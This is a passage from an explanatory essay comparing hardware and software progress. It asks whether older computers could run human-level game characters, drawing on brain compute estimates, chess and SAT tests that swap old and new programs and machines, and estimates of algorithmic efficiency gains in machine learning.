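| Synapse count | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 100,000 to 1,000,000 GB | 8 bits probably enough |
| Communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | – | – |
| Energy ceiling | 10²¹ | – | 8 bits |
| Single-card argument | up to 10¹⁴ | up to 10 GB, later 100 GB | – |
| **Machines** | | | |
| PlayStation 5 (console) | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 16 GB | 32 bits |
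| RTX 4090 (consumer graphics card) | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 24 GB | 32 bits |
| H800 (data-centre chip) | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 80 GB | 16 bits |

The speeds are not strictly comparable, because chips can usually do more operations per second on less precise numbers. But the console reaches the bottom of the range estimated from the synapse count, and the H800 almost exactly matches Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵. On speed alone, one data-centre chip might be enough to run a human-level character.

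Considering memory instead of speed can lead to the opposite conclusion. At one byte per synapse, even the lower count of 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 1,250 H800s or more than 4,000 RTX 4090s. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, an engineer who works on AI chips, calculated from slightly different figures that 17 data-centre chips could supply the operations, while about 960 would be needed to hold the connections. But if Byrnes is right about 10 GB, the brain's memory would fit on any of the three machines. Estimates of the brain's memory therefore differ by a factor of at least 10,000, as much as the estimates of its speed.

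A chip also takes time to read its memory. The RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 GB per second, so it could read a 10 GB store a hundred times a second. Byrnes thinks this is plenty, because people use only a small part of their knowledge at any moment and often need a reminder before they recall something. A 100 GB store would not fit on the card, so the computer would have to keep the inactive part in slower storage.

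Another commenter argued that the card's peak speed is misleading. Graphics processors reach it only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, using each number they fetch in many calculations. A single mind would use most of its numbers only once. If it had to fetch about one byte per operation, the RTX 4090 could manage only around 10¹² operations per second, little more than 1% of its peak. The commenter concluded that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about a hundred of these cards.

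Jacob Cannell, another participant in these debates, objected that compressed information usually takes more computation to use. Byrnes replied by comparing the brain to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a piece of text and learn from it. By his figures, a tenth of the cortex would use about ten times as much in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. He inferred that the brain's bulky storage doesn't save it much computation.

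That reply works only if the two do comparable work. Another reader pointed out that Byrnes was assuming a 2022 language model already held everything that human-level language requires, which is close to what he needed to prove. This is a serious objection to the memory estimate. Byrnes later accepted that a system may need far more capacity while it learns than it needs to store what it finally knows, because it has to keep track of many ideas that turn out to be wrong.

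### The cost of learning

All these figures are for inference compute, and training can take vastly more. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

People seem to learn with much less computation than AI systems. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio for AI systems is several hundred million. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in twenty years. A thousand H800s running at their peak could do that in about a week. That total is about twice the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that one of the commenters gives for training GPT-3.

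By this measure, developers already had enough hardware in 2020 to put a program through a human childhood, but they lacked a program that could learn as much from it as a child does. However, the calculation leaves out the very long evolution that produced the newborn's brain. Some people think evolution filled the brain with intricate machinery that programmers will struggle to reproduce. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary design by trial and error. The size of the genome gives his view some support, since it can hold no more than about 1 GB, but even a short program can be very hard to find.

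He expects the missing program to be a new kind of algorithm rather than a larger language model. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that it might take zero to thirty person-years of research to turn a seemingly irrelevant version of that algorithm into superintelligence. He called this belief unusual, and language models have taken far more work than that to develop.

### Is the brain a good guide?

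The brain had to evolve from slow, unreliable cells, fit inside a skull and run on very little energy. Engineers have none of these restrictions, so they may find methods that need less computing power. The brain is certainly a poor guide to the computing power needed for tasks it did not evolve to do. Multiplying two long numbers in one's head occupies many neurons, but a computer does it in one operation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has observed that playing chess much better than any human takes a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this roughly and found it plausible, because a superhuman chess network has perhaps 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

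For other tasks, it may be hard to improve on the brain's efficiency. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks to use most of the brain and to be performed by it with close to the greatest possible efficiency. Vision, movement and dealing with other people are more likely candidates than chess, because human ancestors depended on them for so long. Dealing with people also matters much more than chess for a character such as a shopkeeper.

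### What a game world removes

A game can spare a character most of the work of seeing, and its animation system can move the character's arms and legs. This reduces the computation needed, but the reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Byrnes puts the visual areas at 18% of the cortex. The cerebellum, which is important for controlling movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons but accounts for about a tenth of its weight and less than a tenth of its energy use. If computation roughly follows weight and energy, leaving out both would reduce it by less than a third. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would fall to about 7 × 10¹⁴, within a range whose top is 10,000 times its bottom.

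The saving matters more for claims about very old machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has guessed that a superintelligence could probably write a human-equivalent program for a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. One critic replied that the chip could not perform even a few operations on every pixel of a live video, but that objection does not apply to a game character. The 286 could still use at most 16 MB of memory, which Byrnes suspects is too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

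The character still has to do everything that comes after perception. The game can supply Belethor with the fact that there is a bucket on his head, but he has to work out that the customer who put it there is probably a thief. That inference, like conversation, draws on general knowledge and judgement, so there is no obvious large part of the brain that his program could do without.

A town of such characters might not need a separate machine for each one, because they could share one copy of their general knowledge and store only their personal memories separately. If several were thinking at once, the chip could fetch each number from memory once and use it for all of them, which would bring it closer to its peak speed. Memory bandwidth is therefore a greater obstacle to the first character than to the next few.

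## What happens when new programs run on old machines, and old programs on new ones?

Estimates based on the brain vary too widely to show whether older computers were fast enough for human-level behaviour. For some narrower tasks, people have tested this directly by running recent programs at the speed of old machines and old programs on recent ones. These tests fill the four cells of the invented shopkeeper table with real programs and computers.

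### Chess

Chess suits this kind of test because people have written chess programs since the 1950s, and Elo ratings put players from different periods on roughly the same scale. The gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match. A player rated 100 Elo higher should take about 64% of the points in a match, and one rated 400 higher about 91%.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, tested whether a better program could have done it on a less powerful computer. He used Stockfish 8, a program from 2016 that examines possible positions several moves ahead and scores them. To imitate slower computers, he limited the number of positions it could examine, and he had it play about 10,000 games against slower copies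 of itself and older programs. At the estimated speed of a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's rating of 2850.

A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke replaced his estimates of processor speed with measurements of Stockfish on old PCs. This moved the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov to about 1997. Programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so better software would have brought the date forward by about nine years. In the original test, Hippke had not limited memory to what old machines had, so the results overstated how well they would play. But nobody had tuned Stockfish for old chips, and he thought doing so might make it a few times faster.

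Paul Christiano prompted the opposite test, running an old program on new hardware, by offering up to $10,000 for a convincing comparison of old and new chess programs. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) compared Rebel 6, rated 2415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, with Stockfish 13, rated 3630 on a modern machine. Rebel 6 came from a series of programs that had won the world computer championship in 1992.

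When Stockfish and Rebel ran on the same modern computer, Stockfish won all of the first thousand games. A rating gap can't be calculated from a perfect score, so Hippke rented a server and ran 1,911 more games, of which Rebel drew 18 and won none. This put Rebel 941 points behind Stockfish, give or take 63, for a rating of about 2689. About 200 times as much computing power had added 274 points to the old program, out of a total gap of 1,215. By this measure, hardware accounts for 23% of the progress and software for 77%.

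Hippke got a different split for a shorter period. Stockfish 3 dates from 2013, and a good desktop processor of 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. The extra speed closed half the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, or 189 of 379 points. He explained the difference by diminishing returns. Each further doubling of speed adds less, so hardware's share shrinks as the period gets longer. Stockfish 8 lost only 14 points when he halved the number of positions it could examine per move from 17.5 million to 8.7 million, but 335 when he halved it from 8,500 to 4,300.

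### Why the starting point changes the answer

Hippke's figure of 77% comes from upgrading the machine first and then crediting software with the rest. His measurements also allow a rough estimate for upgrading the software first. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 could examine about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds he allowed per move, and Stockfish 8 is rated about 2977 when it examines that many.

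Researchers have made this comparison on real old hardware for another problem, Boolean satisfiability (SAT). A SAT solver must determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking circuit designs. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran modern solvers on a 1999 Pentium III computer and solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 server. They gave each solver 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the best result for each combination of solvers and computer.

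| | Chess rating | SAT problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Old program, old machine | 2415 | 73 |
| Old program, new machine | 2689 | 93 |
| New program, old machine | 2977 (estimate) | 106 |
| New program, new machine | 3630 | 195 |

The chess column mixes two versions of Stockfish and ratings from different lists, so its third figure could easily be off by a hundred points. Even so, the order of the upgrades makes a large difference. New software accounts for 46% of the chess improvement if it comes before the new machine and 77% if it comes after. For SAT, its share is 27% or 84%. Hardware and software both limited performance in each case. Software gives the bigger improvement on both machines, though for SAT its lead on the old machine is only 13 problems.

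Christiano (2021) anticipated part of this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Some improvements make a program better on any machine, while others help only on a fast one. He proposed measuring the difference with two matches. One would show how little computing power the new program needs to equal the old program running on its original machine. The other would show how much the old program needs to equal the new program running on a modern machine.

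Nobody ran both matches exactly as he described, but Hippke's results suggest a rough answer. Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move to earn its original rating of 2415. Stockfish 8 reaches about the same rating with 17,000, so at that level the newer program is roughly five times as efficient. Hippke found that at modern speeds, Rebel needed 16 million positions per move to play evenly with Stockfish 13 examining 20,000, or 800 times as many. Stockfish 13 is a better program than Stockfish 8, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Programmers apparently made most of their progress in those 25 years by learning to use fast machines well.

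The same pattern is clearer with the SAT solvers. MapleSat, the best solver on the 2019 server, solved 195 problems there but only 77 on the 1999 computer, just four more than the best old solver managed there. Siege, from 2003, solved 37 problems on the 1999 computer, the fewest of any solver, but on the 2019 server it solved the most of any old solver.

Faster machines also helped people write the new programs. According to Hippke, Stockfish's developers test each change by having the program play thousands of very short games against itself. Versions since Stockfish 12 also evaluate positions with a small neural network, which has to be trained. A 1990s PC could have run something like Stockfish, but developing it on that PC would have been much harder.

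### A digit recogniser from 1989

Neural networks widen the gap between the computation needed to run a program and the computation needed to produce it. A commenter on Christiano's proposal gave the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On a single processor core, with almost no looking ahead, KataGo plays at the level of a strong amateur, which the commenter said older programs could not reach even on large clusters. But training its network on the computers of twenty years earlier would have been infeasible.

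A smaller network allows a fairer comparison. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. It had about 9,760 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it in about 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank images from a later collection to the same size. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original.

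The faster machine alone did not improve accuracy, because the same network with the same training makes about the same number of mistakes on any computer. Karpathy then updated the methods. He changed how the program measured its mistakes and corrected the network, randomly shifted the training images by a pixel, and randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that it could not rely too heavily on any one of them. These changes reduced the errors from 82 to 32. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have meant almost 12 days in 1989, but the finished network ran as fast as before.

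More data helped too. With 50,000 training images instead of 7,291, the network made 54 errors using the old methods and 24 using the new ones. With 2022 knowledge, LeCun's group could have built a much better digit recogniser on their own workstation, so software clearly limited what they achieved.

Hardware would still have limited LeCun's group. Karpathy's test of the larger dataset showed the network about 30 times as many images as the original training did, which would have taken around three months on the 1989 workstation. He could also test an idea in minutes, while each attempt would have taken the group several days, and they would not have known which ideas were worth trying. Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements. He expected further gains to need a bigger network, and thought that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

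### A language model on a 1998 PC

In December 2024 the company EXO Labs ran small language models on a Windows 98 PC that it had bought on eBay for £118.88. The PC had 128 megabytes of memory and a Pentium II processor, whose speed Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* gives as 350 megahertz. EXO Labs started from 700 lines of C code that Karpathy had written and adapted them for a compiler from the 1990s.

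EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* reports speeds in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 260,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, generated a short story at 39 tokens per second, faster than most people read. One with 15 million parameters ran at about one token per second. For Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion parameters, EXO Labs estimated 0.0093 tokens per second, or one every 108 seconds. The model did not fit in memory, so EXO Labs based the estimate on the speed of one piece of it and the time needed to read the rest from disk.

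The smallest model could produce a 20-token reply for Belethor in half a second, but it was built to continue simple stories and could not hold a conversation about his stock. The billion-parameter model would take 36 minutes, and even that model is very small by current standards. So a 1998 PC could have run a program that writes sentences, if anyone could have supplied one, but not a program that talks usefully at the speed of conversation. EXO Labs also used models that had already been trained on modern hardware.

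### The record in other fields

Tests that run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones are rare because old programs are hard to find and harder to run. Fichte and colleagues compared searching for twenty-year-old code to digging through a burnt library. Most comparisons instead subtract an estimate of hardware's contribution from a field's total improvement. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, did this for SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling problems, and machine learning. She found that in many of these areas, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

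For SAT she used the results of international competitions, which ran on the same hardware in 2007 and 2009 and on slightly different hardware in 2011. Among 189 practical and hand-made problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by an average of 35% in two years. A computer that doubled in speed over that period would have cut the time by 50%. The results varied widely, with some problems taking almost as long as before and others a tiny fraction of the time. Solving times improved by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, but by only 9% a year for those that had taken less than a second.

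In Go, a weaker player may start with extra stones on the board as a handicap. Programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but unevenly. In matches against strong teenage players, the handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall at all over a separate three-year period. Tests of several Go programs showed that doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. Grace concluded from this that hardware accounted for around half of the progress, and she reached a similar figure for chess.

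Subtraction has the same weakness as the crossed tests, because the amount credited to hardware depends on which program we imagine running on it. Grace also chose fields where progress was easy to measure, and some of her sources had reasons to advertise that progress. The physics figures, for example, came from a report that argued for more spending on simulations.

To try to avoid a biased selection, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks. A family contains all the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. For each family, they worked out how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem and how much it fell with later discoveries, without running any programs.

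In sorting, the advantage of a better method grows with the length of the list. A simple method sorts n items in roughly n² comparisons, while a better one needs about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million.

Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, and in some of these researchers may have found the best possible method early on. Another 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, because a method that was practical for large problems had replaced one whose number of steps grew exponentially with the size of the problem. No realistic improvement in hardware can do that. The share of families that had improved faster than hardware was 18% for problems with a thousand items, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion.

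### The 43-million-fold improvement

The best-known figure for progress in software is far larger than any of these averages. In *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), PCAST, a group of scientific advisers to the US president, described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. They attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms, for a combined speedup of about 43 million.

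The problem belongs to linear programming, a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when costs and limits are all simple sums. According to 2017 slides by the software company Gurobi, it had 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables, and a 2003 program solved it in 59.1 seconds, 43,500 times as fast as the earliest version, from 1988. At that ratio, the 1988 program would need about 30 days on the same computer. On a 1988 computer, it would need about 82 years, assuming processors then were 1,000 times slower.

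The figure is therefore a calculation about one large problem, and Grace thought it very likely that the example was chosen because it had sped up so much. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared old and new programs on many problems. It found that hardware had become about 20 times faster over that period, and that better algorithms had given a further speedup of about nine times for linear programming and about 50 times for mixed-integer programming, a harder version in which some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers.

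These averages may be too low. Modern programs can solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not finish in any reasonable time, so no ratio can be calculated for those problems. Averages over a longer period are much higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup from software for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2015, and a speedup of about 570,000-fold from hardware over almost the same years. Multiplied, they give about 450 billion.

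One of the main long-running benchmarks for such problems shows software doubling in speed every 13 months for 21 years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the head of Gurobi designed it and had an incentive to show large gains. The benchmark also recorded any run longer than 30,000 seconds as 30,000 seconds, which would have made the early programs look faster than they were.

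### Problems without a specification

Planning problems, SAT and chess all have results that a computer can check. It can calculate which of two plans scores better, and a chess program wins, draws or loses, so Stockfish's developers can test a change overnight without human judges. Sherry and Thompson still left chess out of their study because nobody can prove that a program has found the best move. Grace expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than vaguer ones, partly because developers try to improve the measurements, and warned that her figures would tend to overestimate the progress people care about.

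Of the three meanings of human-level behaviour, playing as well as people is the most like chess, because a shooting game keeps score. A studio could run old bots on new machines and new bots on old ones and fill in the same table. Observers have to judge whether a character seems human, and they are slow and expensive to consult and often disagree. Handling whatever a person could handle is even harder to test, because the test would need a list of situations, and the important ones are those nobody would think to include.

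Digit recognition was a small problem of this sort. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a scribble a 7, but LeCun's group had thousands of images that people had labelled, and the network could learn from those instead of a specification. A large collection of human conversation might do the same for a shopkeeper, though imperfectly, because it would contain few examples of how to respond to unusual situations such as having a bucket on one's head.

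Tasks like these also have a different history from linear programming. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who wrote in 2012 that software for vision and language tended to stall well below human ability, after which further gains were very slow and difficult. Later that year a neural network achieved an error rate of about 15% in a major image-recognition contest, compared with about 25% for other entrants. LeCun, in an email Grace also quotes, described the winning method as his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks. He attributed the change to an extremely efficient program for graphics processors, which could train the network in about a week and so let its makers spend eight months trying variations. Karpathy, in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, also thought that LeCun would have recognised almost everything about the network in 1989. He gave most of the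 credit to the engineers who had made chips faster and disks larger, and to the people who had collected and labelled the images.

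## How fast has machine-learning software improved compared with hardware?

Many measurements of progress in machine learning start from AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. Researchers can't repeat the chess tests on it exactly, because a neural network gets its abilities from training, while a chess program is complete when its programmers release it and anyone can run it on a different computer. Researchers instead compare how much computation different training methods need to produce an equally good network.

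### Software gains in units of computation

The result of such a comparison is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

A method that halves the compute has a gain of 2. Effective compute is the amount that the old method would need to match what the new one achieves:

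effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × actual training compute

Suppose a studio uses 10²⁰ FLOP to train a model to write shopkeepers' dialogue. A new method then produces an equally good model with 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the method's gain is 4. If the studio uses the full 10²⁰ FLOP with the new method, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If it also rents ten times as many chips for the same length of time, its effective compute is 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 40 times what it started with. Because the factors multiply, their powers of ten add, so 0.6 for the method plus 1 for the chips gives 1.6.

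The example assumes a gain of 4 for training runs of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of the compute used, because some innovations save more in larger runs. Most earlier estimates used a single number.

### Reaching an old score with less computation

One way to estimate the trend is to choose a score that an old network achieved and measure how much computation later methods need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their version of AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They trained later networks from scratch, mostly with published code and recommended settings, and measured the computation each one used to match that score.

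By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capacity every two years, would have given an elevenfold improvement over the same seven years. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet but more than twice as much computation per pass, so it needed 4.3 times less computation overall.

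These numbers depend on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also trained the later networks with adjustments that shrank gradually instead of in sudden steps, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

Counting operations also leaves out software that makes better use of a chip. The computation needed to reach a higher score on the same images fell about tenfold. In a public contest to train a network to that score for the least money, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Some of the saving came from programs that left the chips idle less often, though better chips, cheaper rental and better methods also contributed.

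A more serious difficulty is that the measured pace of software improvement depends on the target score. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that the pace could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one. An old method can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra computation, so the new method seems to save little. If the target is hard, the old method might need an enormous amount or never reach it, and software seems to explain nearly all of the progress.

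### Fitting a model to many results

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than a hundred image-recognition networks, so they did not need to choose a target score. Their model predicts accuracy from the training compute, the number of training images and the year. If a later network is more accurate than an earlier one that used the same compute and data, they attribute the difference to better algorithms. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

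They also had to divide the credit among algorithms, compute and data, which depends on which improvement comes first, as in the shopkeeper table. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order. In the shopkeeper example, the new machine adds 90 comparisons if it comes first and 360 if it comes second, an average of 225. The new program adds 30 or 300, an average of 165. The averages add up to the total improvement of 390, so the machine gets 58% of the credit and the program 42%.

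For most pairs of real networks, algorithms were credited with between 25% and 70% of the improvement. Their share was 71% from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25% from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the result still depends on which two networks one compares.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula for how well a language model predicts the next piece of text:

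L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's average error, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of text in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. Better software is represented by replacing N and D with effective values that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A model with a billion parameters in a later year therefore counts as having more than a billion.

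Training a model takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so improvements in the use of parameters and of data multiply. If T_N and T_D are the times in which effective parameters and effective data double, the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. The actual estimate of the doubling time for effective compute was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

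Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain. However, Ho and colleagues note that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold saving, and that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models. They estimated that the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2017, brought a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46. Hernandez and Brown had found a gain of 61 on a single translation test.

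*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that a fitted model needs a lot of data, which is rarely available, and assumes a formula that is unlikely to be exactly true.

### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that everyone has equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the result, because some laboratories have better methods than others, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their methods are.

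If the laboratories with the best methods used less data than their rivals and still produced leading models, some models trained on little text would do surprisingly well. A statistician comparing published results would then underestimate the benefit of larger datasets. Because datasets also grew over the years, the statistician would attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time, and therefore to better software. If the best laboratories used the most data instead, the statistician would give software too little credit.

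Whitfill tested this with simulated results in which software improved by 45% a year. When good methods tended to be used with small datasets (a correlation of −0.5), the standard calculation gave 93%. With a correlation of +0.5, it gave 16.5%. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Whitfill also found a reason to suspect that the real estimate is too high. In experiments that keep the training method fixed, β, which measures how quickly more data reduces the error, is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues had estimated about 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress, so a value nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and the two values could differ for other reasons, including the size of the models.

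The rate measures how quickly powers of ten accumulate, so if the same correction applied to parameters as well as data, a gain of 4.3 powers of ten (22,000-fold) would shrink to about 0.5 (threefold). That seems too low, at least for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain in seven years, and because they trained the networks themselves, laboratories' choices of dataset could not have biased their result in this way. But no equally direct measurement supports a gain near 22,000-fold for language.

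### Estimates in 2026

Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a review for Epoch AI in February 2026. He still thought progress had probably been faster than he had earlier estimated. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and he gave an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

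The new guess is higher partly because it covers more of the training process. The 2024 study considered only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The new guess includes post-training, which teaches the model skills such as following instructions and solving problems step by step. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave roughly a tenfold gain on some tests. Few companies publish how much compute they use for post-training, so there is little data behind this part of the guess.

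| What the estimate covers | Time for the compute needed to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet's score, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, fitted model, from 2012 | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5 (1.4 to 8) |
| Language models, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Language models, all training, 2026 best guess | 3.6 months (2.1 to 12) | 10 (2 to 50) |

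The studies in the review have central estimates of a 3- to 20-fold gain in training efficiency per year, and their error bars together run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Comparing individual models released close together can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

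Epoch AI's review also contains a good argument against its own best guess that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's software would be about a million times as efficient. But the two networks have broadly similar designs, so either the guess is too high or most of the gain came from something other than the design.

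### How much of the gain is better data?

One possible source of the improvement is better training data. Ho credits the strongest version of this argument to the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers used to train models on largely unsorted web pages and now filter the text, adjust the mixture and add large amounts of synthetic data generated by other models. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

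In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, a more than thirtyfold gain in training efficiency. However, this figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so part of the apparent software gain comes from hardware. A company also can't use distillation to surpass the best existing model, because it needs a better model to learn from.

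Ho and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. They estimated that more efficient use of data accounted for 16.8% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and more efficient use of parameters for 2.1%. But their method cannot distinguish better text from an algorithm that learns more from the same text, and Ho says that small changes to the method sometimes reversed the result. Gundlach and colleagues judged from the literature that data selection had given at most a threefold gain, but considered this highly uncertain. Some of the studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very rapid progress.

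Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the gain and scale-dependent innovations for much of the rest, but he isn't sure the numbers add up. Data count as software here, so his explanation leaves the split between hardware and software mostly unchanged. It still matters in practice to a game studio, because a published algorithm is free to copy, but somebody has to write, record or generate good examples of how a shopkeeper deals with a thief.

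### Three hardware trends

The rate of hardware improvement depends on the measure, and the slowest to improve is price-performance, the computation per second that a dollar of equipment buys. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Performance per dollar barely grew until the middle of 2024, then rose faster as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the peak performance of its 2016 P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, so each dollar buys roughly 37 times more performance.

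The total computing power of the chips sold has grown faster than price-performance because customers have also spent more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If price-performance rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year to produce 2.5-fold growth. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, which have the same peak speed as the H800. At 30% of its peak speed, it would need about 13 hours to match the computation used to train GPT-4.

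The compute that companies use for a single training run has grown fastest, about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. The cost of these runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year, so the compute bought per dollar has grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the trend in price-performance.

Epoch AI separates the growth of training runs since 2018 into three parts. The speed of each chip rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips contributed only about a quarter of the growth. Companies cannot keep lengthening their runs at that rate, because a model that takes too long to train will be out of date when it is finished. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects the largest to reach that length around 2027.

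Comparisons of hardware and software are often wrong because they mix these trends. A software gain of tenfold a year is twice as fast as the growth of training runs and nearly seven times as fast as the growth of price-performance. At the older estimate of 2.7-fold a year, software still improves faster than price-performance but more slowly than training runs grow.

### From 2012 to 2023 in powers of ten

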